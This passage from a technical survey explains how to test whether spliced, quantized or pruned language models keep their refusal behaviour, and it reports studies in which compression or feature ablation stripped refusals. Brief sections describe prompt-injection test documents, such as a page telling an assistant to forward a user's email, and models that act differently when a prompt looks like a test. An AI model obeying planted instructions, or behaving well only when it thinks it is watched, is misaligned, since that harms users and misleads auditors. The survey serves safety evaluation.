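A bad splice can make a model produce gibberish, so the judge should have at least four labels: full refusal, partial refusal, compliance and incoherence. Yeo and colleagues found that responses without a refusal phrase were often not successful jailbreaks, and that Llama Guard frequently gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant text. They instead used HarmBench's classifier, which checks for the harmful behaviour itself. The labelling instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also count an answer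 as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for.

People have to check the judge by hand. Hand-checking is fairly reliable for refusal, since pairs of annotators agreed on 94–98% of the answers in XSTest. Rao and colleagues' annotators agreed more often on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was harmful.

Even a good judge produces false flips. If it mislabels 2% of answers at random, then on 600 prompts it will report about 600 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 24 flips between two models that never differ. People should read both answers for every reported flip, without knowing which model wrote which. They should also read a random sample of the other prompts, because the judge may have missed real flips.

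### Comparing prompt by prompt

Suppose a tester runs 600 harmful prompts. The original refuses 570 of them, or 95%, and the spliced model refuses 552, or 92%. Matching the answers prompt by prompt gives:

| | Spliced model refuses | Spliced model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 546 | 24 |
| Original complies | 6 | 24 |

The model loses 24 refusals and gains six, so the decision changes on 30 prompts, or 5%, but the refusal rate falls by only 18 prompts, or 3 points. The new refusals concern different requests, so they don't make the lost ones any less harmful.

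McNemar's exact test checks whether the refusal rate has changed. It ignores the 570 prompts on which the models agree. If the splice had no tendency in either direction, each of the 30 flips would be equally likely to be a lost or a gained refusal, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is

p = 2 · [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ = 2 · 768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0014,

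where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 30. An ordinary comparison of 95% with 92%, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, gives only p ≈ 0.035. Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard prompts, so it detects smaller changes.

The test can't establish equivalence. If the 30 flips had split 15 to 15, p would be 1, although the spliced model would have answered 15 requests that the original refused. For a safety claim, the tester should set a limit on the rate of lost refusals in advance and check that the upper confidence bound on that rate is within it. With 24 lost refusals in 600 prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 5.6%, so a claim that the splice loses at most 2% would fail.

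Random judge errors would produce about as many false gains as false losses, so they could account for a few flips on each side but not for a split of 24 to 6. Reading the 30 pairs would show which flips are real. A sample of the 570 agreements needs checking too. If people read 100 of them and find no mistakes, the judge could still have missed a flip in up to about 3% of the 570, or 17 prompts.

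### Counting over-refusal

The same table works for harmless prompts, where the harmful flip is a gained refusal. Suppose the original refuses 35 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions and the spliced model refuses 37, with 8 refusals gained and 6 lost. The refusal rate rises by only 0.8 points, and the exact test gives p ≈ 0.79, but the decision changes on 14 of the 250 questions.

The two tables are more informative together. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of their 11 directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, as if the directions acted like a single control. If a splice lowers both refusal rates, it may only have made the model more compliant. If it lowers refusal of harmful requests and raises refusal of harmless ones, the model has become worse at telling them apart, which is a more serious fault. To measure this directly, the tester counts the matched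 pairs in which the original refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, then checks how many of those the spliced model still gets right.

Some prompts don't fit either table. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, a flat refusal and a fluent but careless answer can both be bad. *Risk and Refusal* found that guidance from clinicians reduced refusals and improved the answers in ways that the refusal mechanism didn't explain. For such prompts, people with relevant training should rate the quality of both models' answers.

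### Other safety behaviours

Other behaviours need their own prompts, but the paired comparison stays the same.

A test of honesty starts with questions that the original model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The tester then asks the same questions with a reason to answer falsely, such as a user who insists on the wrong answer or a system prompt that rewards pleasing the customer. Without the neutral version, the tester can't tell whether the replacement made the model dishonest or made it lose the fact. Questions that nobody could answer test whether the model still answers "I don't know". A refusal test doesn't cover honesty, although the two may be connected inside the model. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed the standard refusal direction from seven models, the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by 3 to 8 points.

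Testing resistance to hidden instructions requires documents with an instruction planted in them, such as a web page that tells the assistant to forward the user's email. Each document should also appear without the planted text, to check that the model can do the task. A third version should contain harmless commands that belong there, such as the steps of a recipe, because a model that ignores every command in a document is also broken. The tester scores whether each model obeys the planted instruction and whether it completes the user's task.

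Some models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. This can be measured with pairs of prompts that make the same request, one written to look like an evaluation and the other like ordinary use, with realistic names, files and typing errors. The replacement should preserve the difference in behaviour between the two versions. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of the requests that look like tests and 80% of those that look real, while the spliced model refuses 85% of both. Both models refuse 85% on average, but the spliced model no longer treats the two versions differently. An auditor studying it would wrongly conclude that the original behaves the same whether or not a prompt looks like a test. Most public safety prompts look like tests, so they can't show this difference on their own.

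## What has happened to refusal when parts were replaced

Researchers have counted lost refusals in many quantized and pruned models, but hardly ever in a model with an SAE or transcoder spliced in. Most evidence on SAEs is indirect, such as how well an SAE reconstructs the refusal direction or what happens when researchers amplify a feature linked to refusal.

### How well two SAEs rebuild the refusal direction

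The two SAEs in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* differ much more on refusal than their standard scores suggest. Kissane and colleagues trained both on the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and one on chat logs, with 32,768 learned directions each:

| Training text | Test text | Active directions per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.16% | 96.18% |
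| Pile | Chat logs | 75 | 75.42% | 95.07% |
| Chat logs | Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 93.66% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 97.11% |

The two recover nearly the same share of the loss on chats, so someone studying this chat model might reasonably pick either.

To compare them on refusal, Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They computed the refusal direction r, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds, at the last position. They then did the same with each SAE's reconstructions to get a rebuilt direction r̂. The decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction, so

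r̂ = Σ Δf_i · d_i,

where d_i is the i-th learned direction and Δf_i is how much more strongly it fires, on average, on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The chat-trained SAE's r̂ was much closer to r, both in cosine similarity and in relative squared error.

They also tested how few directions each SAE needs to approximate r. They ranked the directions by the size of Δf_i, kept the top k, and refitted the weights to match r. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 directions to beat a single direction from the chat-trained SAE. The number of directions matters most for interpreting the SAE. A splice passes on every active direction at once, so the error in r̂ is the better guide to what the later layers would receive.

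The features suggest what the Pile SAE misses. The two chat features that rose most on harmful requests fire on the control tokens at the end of such requests, just before a refusal. The top Pile feature also fires on control tokens, but often after an assistant's answer, and the next one fires on line breaks in text about chemistry. The Pile feature most aligned with r fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile while harmful instructions are rare, so the SAE learns a direction only for harmful text. If they are right, the Pile SAE could preserve the model's recognition of harm but lose some of its signal to refuse, since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the two separately.

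The training text mattered more than the model the SAE was trained on. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model's activations. Even an SAE trained on users' instructions alone, with 100 million tokens instead of 400 million, did better than the Pile SAE.

These results come from one very small model and a single SAE per dataset, so some of the gap could be due to chance in training. They also concern a direction, and Kissane and colleagues did not count refusals with either SAE spliced in. In their one experiment on answers, they removed a single direction from the original model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the best-aligned chat feature bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the best Pile feature, and slightly more effectively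 than removing r itself. This shows that the chat feature matters to refusal in the original model, but not how often the model would refuse if it ran on either SAE's reconstruction.

Newer SAEs may have the same weakness. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for three Qwen3 chat models, trained on educational web text and scored on held-out text from the same collection. This combination of chat model and web text did worse in the earlier comparison. These SAEs are a newer type, so that result may not apply to them, but their good scores on web text are no reason to expect the models to keep refusing when the SAEs are spliced in.

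### Turning a feature up is a different test

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, came close to measuring refusal under a plain splice. They trained an SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and found features that fire while the model refuses to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then steered the model by holding one of these features at a high value on every token.

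Without steering, the original model, with no SAE spliced in, refused 58.33% of the harmful prompts in WildGuard's test set and 90.50% of those in XSTest. When O'Brien and colleagues steered the model, they added the SAE's error term back, so the next layer received the original activation plus the effect of the changed feature. Reconstruction error therefore affected none of their refusal results.

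They did run the SAE without steering on three benchmarks:

| | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |

This run probably left out the error term. With the error term included, the SAE's output would equal the original activation exactly, and the scores could differ only through rounding. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the SAE leaves performance largely unaffected, which is fair for accuracy. But they don't report a refusal rate for this run. Using the same WildGuard and XSTest prompts here would have shown whether this SAE changes refusal.

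Such a test would also have been fairly easy to pass. About 86% of the SAE's training examples were web text, but the rest included real chats, synthetic jailbreaks and the training part of WildGuard's own dataset. Good results on WildGuard would have been evidence about held-out examples similar to some of the SAE's training data, and might not extend to an SAE trained on web text alone.

The steering results show that refusal can depend strongly on a few SAE features. O'Brien and colleagues took 52 features that were active during the Molotov refusal, fixed them one at a time at a value of 12, and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard. The share of harmful prompts refused ranged from 34% to 97%, compared with about 58% without steering. The extremes are outside sampling error, though many of the smaller changes are within it.

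The feature behind the 34% result relates to philosophy. With it turned up, the model refused 34% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a prompt was harmful. Some of this may be mislabelling, because the steered model tended to discuss philosophy whatever the question, and a classifier could easily misjudge such answers. *REINS* (2026), another steering study, similarly reports that some earlier methods only appeared to make the model safe, because its output had collapsed.

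A value of 12 is also far from an ordinary reconstruction error, since answers mostly began to change only above 10. The experiment therefore shows that refusal is sensitive to these features, but not how much a plain splice would disturb them.

Published refusal rates are hard to find for models run with an SAE or transcoder spliced in and no steering or error terms. Two results described earlier give some reason for concern. Smith and colleagues' probes detected harmful intent less well from an SAE's reconstruction than from the original activations. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a scrambled request, error terms dominated. A splice that discards those terms could plausibly lose that refusal, but Ameisen and colleagues did not report trying it.

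### Quantized models that kept their quality and lost refusals

The evidence on compression is much more direct. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their originals or the most precise version available. None of the models was much larger than 7 billion parameters. Some versions used GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, at six levels from Q8 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2. The others used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods whose rounding depends on sample text.

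Every version answered the same harmful requests and the same tests of quality. Kadadekar flagged a version as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth missed it narrowly on quality. The quality column gives BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference text:

| Model | Method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
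|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3 | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2 | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF Q2 | −2.12 | −11.36 |

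The three largest losses of refusal are easier to detect than they appear, because an equivalence test should flag an 8-point rise in quality just as it would flag a fall. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B is a better example of a hidden loss, because it lost about 21 points of refusal while its quality score didn't change.

Refusal rates changed little in the milder formats. Across the 22 GGUF versions at Q4 and above, the refusal rate as judged by a language model never changed by more than 2.73 points. These are net changes, so some prompts may have flipped from refusal to compliance while others flipped the other way. Kadadekar's overall checks rejected one of the six Q4 versions, and Kadadekar recommends Q5 only as a starting point for review.

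The borderline cases depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both a list of phrases and a judge, and for one version of Mistral 7B the two differed by 65 points. The table above doesn't seem to use the judge's counts, because the largest change they show for any Q3 version is 8.18 points. By those counts, the Q3 version of Llama 3.2 1B would fall below the 10-point cutoff. The largest losses appear with both methods, and by the judge's count they reach 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled a sample of the answers, all ten versions kept their classification.

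Kadadekar also correlated three quality scores with several safety scores within each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, about 35 of the 36 pairings would split this way, because six models would all show the same sign by chance only about 3% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with no stable relationship, which is enough to make quality a poor substitute for a refusal test.

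Versions that refused less tended to lose their stock openings and begin their refusals in more varied ways. A score built from four such changes in wording flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs on these same models, so the score needs testing on new ones before anyone relies on it.

### When quantization makes a model refuse more

Compression doesn't always weaken refusal. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found changes in both directions among three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

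Kaya tested each model in two ways. In the free start, the model received 400 held-out jailbreak prompts and answered normally. In the forced start, it received 562 plainly harmful requests, and Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for it. This tests whether the model will turn back once an answer has begun to comply. A language model then judged whether each answer did what the user had asked. The default 4-bit versions changed the share of such answers as follows:

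| Change in points | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only Qwen's +6.2 and Llama's −10.3 were significant after correction for multiple tests. The forced-start result may understate the harm. When Kaya labelled a sample of the answers by hand, the estimated shift for Qwen2.5 3B was 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The difference came mostly from answers that hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply.

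The 4-bit Llama refused both harmful requests and harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks more often, so it became more cautious in general rather than better at recognizing harm. This is a failure of equivalence, and it hurts users with legitimate requests. Someone who tested the model only on harmful prompts might mistake the change for an improvement.

Some refusals were also lost despite the net fall in compliance. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses the share of the original's refusals that flip to compliance as its main safety measure. Kaya's counts allow a similar calculation. The original Llama did not carry out 220 of the 400 jailbreak requests. The 4-bit version carried out 13 of those 220, or 5.9%, and did not carry out 54 requests that the original had. An auditor who allowed at most 2% of refusals to disappear would reject this version, even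 though it complied less overall.

Some of those 13 flips are probably noise. Kaya also tested 8-bit versions as a control. They barely changed the models' likelihoods, but in the forced start they changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts. The flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Kaya therefore doesn't count a changed label on one prompt as evidence of an effect, and looks only for a shift in the overall rate. That is reasonable for testing whether quantization shifts a model in one direction. It is too lenient for a strict claim of equivalence, because a flip the other way on another prompt doesn't help a user who has received harmful instructions.

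### The particular error matters more than its size

To find out why refusal changed, Kaya compared the real rounding error with other errors of the same size. If W is a weight matrix and ΔW its rounding error, the quantized model uses W + ΔW. Kaya ran models with

W + α · ΔW

for values of α from −1, the mirror image of the real error, to 2. Other runs used random noise of the same size, or the real error with its entries shuffled.

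The random and shuffled errors changed compliance by up to several points in either direction, but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift, and scaling the error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Half of the rounding error barely changed Llama's likelihood but lowered its compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points. The pattern of the error therefore determined the direction of the change, which neither the size of the error nor the likelihood predicted well.

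Comparing formats gave the same result. MXFP4, the coarsest, damaged likelihood most in every model. It left Qwen2.5 3B's forced-start result almost unchanged but reduced Llama's compliance in the free start by 16 points. The Q4 GGUF version changed neither model's results, while another format with the same number of bits per weight changed Qwen's.

Kadadekar and Kaya both found that the Q4 GGUF format changes refusal little, but their results differ for AWQ on Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar measured a 23-point drop in refusal, while Kaya found no clear shift. They used different prompts, judges and quantization software, and each result could be right for the files tested. A claim that "AWQ preserves refusal in Llama 3.2 3B" is therefore too vague to test unless it names the particular quantized file.

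### Removing whole layers

Pruning can do more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole Transformer layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters: two of 16 layers from Llama 3.2 1B and from OLMo 2 1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2 1.7B, and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5 1.5B. They then gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest.

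Before pruning, the four models refused 66% to 97% of the harmful prompts. Afterwards they refused 29% to 51%. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is at most about 10 points either way, so the drop is much too large to be chance.

The pruned models may not have given that many more harmful answers. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, and they did not judge whether the other answers were harmful. The pruned models had also lost almost all their ability to do mathematics and call tools, and the pruned Llama wrote valid JSON for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it. A model this damaged may fail to refuse because it can't write anything coherent.

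The phrase list used to detect refusals agreed with hand labels on 92% of 240 answers. It also contained a mistake any tester could make. The list included "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, but Llama 3.2 writes it with a curly one, so the list missed those refusals.

Dhoka and colleagues then "healed" the pruned models by training them briefly on answers from the original. Where refusal ended up depended heavily on the training data. The original Qwen refused 97% of harmful prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Healing on an even mixture of data, which included examples of refusals, brought back the excessive caution, with 59% of harmless prompts refused. Another mixture contained no safety data, and the result was very different:

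| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| Pruned, then healed without safety data | 50% | 94% | 72% |

The healed model refuses about half as many harmful requests as the original, yet the average, which the paper uses as its safety score, is almost fully restored. The healed model may be more useful for many people, but it is not equivalent to the original. The average also understates damage because a model that never refuses anything scores 50%. The pruned Llama kept 75% of its original score, but only about 39% of its original lead over such a model.

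### Pruning that tries to protect refusal

If compression damages refusal by accident, a method that looks for the relevant parts might avoid it. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, modified an existing method that chooses which channels of the network to skip while the model runs. A channel here is one input to a layer's weight matrix. Their version works in three steps:

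1. Before deployment, record how active each channel is on harmful and on harmless prompts.
2. For each new batch of prompts, run a small sample of the tokens a few layers ahead, and check which of the two records the activity resembles more.
3. If it resembles the harmful record, keep the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, and prune among the rest.

At a pruning ratio of 30%, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of jailbreak prompts with this method, 38% with the unmodified method and 32% with random pruning, so the protection clearly helped. But without a refusal rate for the unpruned model, we can't tell how much refusal survived. A rate of 57% would mean almost no loss if the unpruned model refused 60% of the prompts, but a large loss if it refused 95%.

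Another set of scores comes closer to testing equivalence, because Patel and colleagues defined the unpruned model's score as perfect. If accuracy here means agreement with that model's decisions, the protected version of Llama 2 still differed from it on about 26% of prompts, and the unprotected version on about 38%. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text and table give different values for some of the same results.

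The test prompts were also new examples from the same collection as the prompts used to make the channel records. A jailbreak unlike those in the collection might not resemble the harmful record, and the method would then prune as if the request were harmless. Patel and colleagues acknowledge the risk of missing unsafe inputs.

### How far this carries over to SAEs and transcoders

The finding most likely to apply to other replacements is that a network can score well on average even when its refusal is badly damaged. Harmful requests are rare in the text used to compute the average, so errors on them have little effect on the score. This is true whichever component is replaced and however the error enters the network.

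In Kaya's experiments, the size and direction of the change in refusal varied between formats of the same model, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of an SAE. Refusal might fall, rise or stay the same, so each replacement needs its own test.

A splice might do worse than 4-bit quantization. Simple rounding uses no training data, so it has no particular tendency to fail on harmful requests. An SAE learns from a sample of text and uses few directions for whatever that sample lacks. If the SAE was trained on web text, what's lacking includes requests followed by refusals. Dhoka and colleagues' healing results show a similar dependence on data, since the mixture without refusals produced a model that refused far less.

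SAE errors also tend to be larger than those from 4-bit quantization. The chat-trained SAE of Kissane and colleagues added 0.39 nats of loss on chats, while Kaya's default 4-bit versions added 0.04 to 0.14 nats on the original models' own answers. The SAE probably disturbs its model several times as much, though the comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

However, quantization usually changes every layer, while a single SAE changes one place in the network. Later layers may then make up for the damage, especially if the model has backup features for refusal, as Prakash and colleagues suggest. This argument gets weaker with each added replacement, and it gives little reason to expect refusal to survive when every MLP block is replaced with a transcoder.

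Depth pruning is the most similar to a splice, because removing a layer is the same as deleting its attention and MLP outputs. It measures the ceiling used in choosing a tolerance. The fall to between 29% and 51% therefore shows roughly how far refusal could drop in small models if the replacements for a few whole layers contributed nothing useful. A decent transcoder should do better on average, though it could do worse than deletion on particular prompts.

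Compression research also casts doubt on the measure Kissane and colleagues used. Kadadekar computed the refusal direction in the AWQ and GPTQ versions and found that its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in all of them, even those that had lost more than 50 points of refusal. Kaya found that rounding errors pushed activations along the refusal direction both in versions whose behaviour changed and in versions whose behaviour didn't.

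One possible explanation is that the signal weakened without changing direction, which cosine similarity can't detect but relative squared error, also reported by Kissane and colleagues, would. Another is that the signal arrives intact but the damaged later layers no longer turn it into a refusal. In either case, an SAE that rebuilds the direction well could still lose refusals, so the chat-trained SAE's better score is only a reason to test it first.

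Kaya's scaling experiment is easy to adapt to a splice. With c(h) for the original component's output and r(h) for the replacement's, the tester passes on

c(h) − α · [c(h) − r(h)].

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the plain splice. The tester measures refusal at several values between 0 and 1, and also at −1 and 2. The tester then repeats the measurement with the error at each position replaced by one of the same length in a random direction. If refusal shifts with the real error but not with the random ones, the cause is the specific errors this replacement makes, and training it on more suitable text might help. If random errors shift refusal as much, the replacement is probably just too inaccurate. If the shift grows in proportion to the error, as it did for quantized weights, it is twice as large at α = 2 as at α = 1, and the tester needs only about a quarter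 as many prompts to detect it.

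## A complete test plan, and how to judge someone else's

All of these tests must share one budget. The following example, whose details and results are invented, goes through the whole process. A team has trained a transcoder to replace the MLP block in layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Because the transcoder's features are easier to read, the team wants to run a safety audit on the spliced model and report the findings as facts about the original.

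The team first writes a claim with all five parts:

"When the transcoder replaces the layer 16 MLP block at every position, with no error terms, at most 1% of prompts in each of six listed populations give a mean KL divergence above 0.05 nats per token or a different decision to answer or refuse."

A limit of 1% suits an audit that estimates how often the model complies with harmful requests. An audit that looks for a single catastrophic answer would need a much lower limit.

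### Dividing the budget

The team can run 30,000 prompts through both models. The usual way to divide a sample among strata is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) defines as giving each stratum a number of samples proportional to its size times its standard deviation. This minimizes the variance of the overall average, but the gain can be modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), the mean squared error was about 84% of that of uniform sampling with an approximate version, and about 91% with the same number of samples in every stratum.

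For this claim, Neyman allocation also optimizes the wrong quantity. Suppose ordinary chats make up 95% of traffic and 0.2% of them fail, while disguised harmful requests make up 0.1% of traffic and 7% of them fail. If the team divided 11,000 prompts between these two strata by Neyman's rule, only about 66 would be disguised requests. Even if all 66 passed, their true failure rate could be as high as 4.4%.

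The claim has to hold in each population separately, so each stratum needs enough prompts to support its own decision. With 2,000 prompts, a stratum can have up to 12 failures and still have a 95% upper bound below 1%. A transcoder with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then pass about four times in five, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass less than one time in twenty. Long prompts take much more compute, so the long-prompt stratum has only 1,000 prompts and can have at most four failures. The smaller sample makes the test harder to pass, and a transcoder with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it more than half the time.

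The team uses 11,000 prompts for the six samples and 8,000 for the search. The other 11,000 are a second sample of the same six populations, which the team keeps sealed for one complete retest.

### The first results

| Stratum | Prompts run | Over tolerance | 95% upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 2,000 | 4 | 0.46% | Pass |
| Rare tokens | 2,000 | 9 | 0.78% | Pass |
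| Long contexts | 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | Pass |
| Held-out tasks | 2,000 | 7 | 0.66% | Pass |
| Safety prompts, plainly worded | 2,000 | 6 | 0.59% | Pass |
| Safety prompts, disguised | 2,000 | 134 | 7.7% | Fail |
| Search | 8,000 | 212 | None | Investigate two causes |

The transcoder passes the test on ordinary chats but fails badly on disguised requests. In 52 of the 134 failures, the spliced model refused a request that the original answered, which would have falsely reassured an auditor.

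A search can't estimate a failure rate, so the 212 failures it found don't refute this claim. Most were requests hidden in stories, which is consistent with the stratum that failed. The rest mixed two scripts in one sentence, and the next test should include a stratum for such inputs. In a positive control, the search found nine of ten planted differences. The bound for held-out tasks covers only the mixture of tasks that the team chose.

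These bounds hold only if the team runs each sample to its planned size. Suppose a tester stops at 300 prompts if none has failed, at 475 if only one has, or at 630 if only two have. Each stopping point would give a valid 95% bound of 1% if the tester had fixed it in advance. But with all three available, a transcoder with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences for testers who want to watch the results as they arrive. These intervals stay valid however often someone checks them, but they are wider than an interval for a fixed sample size computed from the same data.

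The team should have people check a good number of the labels the automatic judge is confident about, as well as those it is unsure about. In the audit, that includes pairs where the judge is sure that both models refused. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies which labels to check when developers must decide whether an update kept a model's accuracy within a tolerance. If people rarely check the confident labels, each one they do check has to represent many others, and a single wrong one could change the estimate drastically. A valid test has to allow for such an error even if none turns up, so evidence accumulates slowly. Neyman allocation, which concentrates checks on the labels the judge is unsure about, needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Under the paper's method, people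 instead check each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

### Three honest responses

The team can narrow the claim by dropping disguised requests. Because they would be choosing which populations to keep after seeing the results, they need stricter bounds, since each of the six could have passed by luck. Dividing the 5% chance of error among the six raises the rare-token bound from 0.78% to 0.95%, which is still below the limit, and the other four bounds stay lower. The narrower claim is sound, but it doesn't cover disguised requests, and people who want harmful help have good reason to disguise their requests.

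The second option is to refit the transcoder on disguised requests. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) compared ways to adapt an SAE that reconstructed United Nations debates poorly. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on debates raised its explained variance there from 69% to 85% but lowered it on general web text from 72% to 52%. Their own method, SAEBoost, which adds a second SAE, raised the debate figure only to 77% but left the general-text figure unchanged. A refit can therefore cause failures in strata that passed before, so the team has to retest all six.

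The retest needs fresh prompts because the upper bounds assume that the transcoder is independent of the test prompts, and refitting on those prompts breaks the assumption. In the extreme case, a component could memorize the correct outputs for 2,000 prompts and fail on every other prompt. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) likewise point out that a test set gives a valid estimate for a predictor only while the predictor doesn't depend on it.

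Suppose the team refits the transcoder using the disguised requests from the first test:

| Disguised requests | Prompts run | Over tolerance | Apparent 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused from the refit | 2,000 | 3 | 0.39% (invalid) |
| Fresh, from the sealed reserve | 2,000 | 31 | 2.1% |

The refit greatly reduced the failure rate, but the claim still fails. Someone who tested only on the old prompts would have concluded that it holds.

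Reusing a test set isn't always so harmful. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes a project that built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks and found little or no overfitting after years of reuse. But researchers had used the old test sets to compare models, not to train them, so the result doesn't justify testing on the data used for refitting.

The team could refit again, but it has now used up its reserve. If it keeps refitting until something passes, the chance of a false pass also grows with each attempt, even with fresh prompts every time. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of samples needed for T rounds, each with a new test set, as

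T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in the estimate and δ is the total chance of exceeding it in any round. With δ at 5%, five rounds need about seven times as many samples as one. Dwork and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative, in which an algorithm guards the test set and reveals very little about it. When the result on the test set agrees with the result on the training data, the algorithm confirms only that, and otherwise it adds noise to its answer.

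The third response is to abandon this use and run the audit's disguised requests on the original model. The team can still use the transcoder to find features that might cause a refusal, as long as they test each candidate on the original. For a safety audit, this is probably the best choice until a refitted transcoder passes on fresh prompts.

### Questions for a published claim

A reader of someone else's claim usually has only a few sentences and a table. These questions work best in order, because the first two can settle whether the numbers concern the replacement at all:

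1. Did the run include error terms or freeze any part of the model?
2. Which components did the researchers replace together, and what input did each receive?
3. What population did the test inputs come from, and which inputs did the researchers exclude?
4. How many independent inputs did they use, and how high a failure rate could those have missed?
5. What did they measure, and how do the results compare with rerunning the original and with deleting the component?
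6. Does the conclusion go beyond what they tested?

On the first question, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the error terms of residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, while removing those of attention and MLP SAEs did less damage.

The second question has three common answers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes replacing one layer at a time, replacing all layers while each receives the original model's activations, and replacing all layers while each receives the disturbed activations from the layers before it. A perfect replacement would do about equally well in all three tests, but only the third runs the fully spliced model.

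### The questions applied to one claim

Mao and colleagues looked for transcoder features that help Qwen-3 models keep notes about a user. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the features they found for extracting facts and for answering from stored notes had no detectable effect. A poor transcoder could also produce that result by failing to represent features the model uses. Mao and colleagues say the replacement model matches the original on 98.7% of tokens, "ruling out decomposition quality" as the explanation.

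The paper doesn't specify what input each transcoder received, or whether this comparison used the error terms and frozen attention of its tracing model. The mean KL divergence was 0.0004 nats, which would be remarkable for a model with all 28 MLP blocks replaced and no error terms. If error terms were included, the result would be unremarkable, since rounding alone could explain the few mismatches.

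The population is narrow, covering only single memory operations scored at the first word of the answer's content. For one of the three operations, that word has to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE, so the format alone rules out almost the entire vocabulary. When tracing circuits, Mao and colleagues kept only cases the model got right and excluded those where it was about to produce punctuation. They don't say whether they filtered the fidelity prompts the same way.

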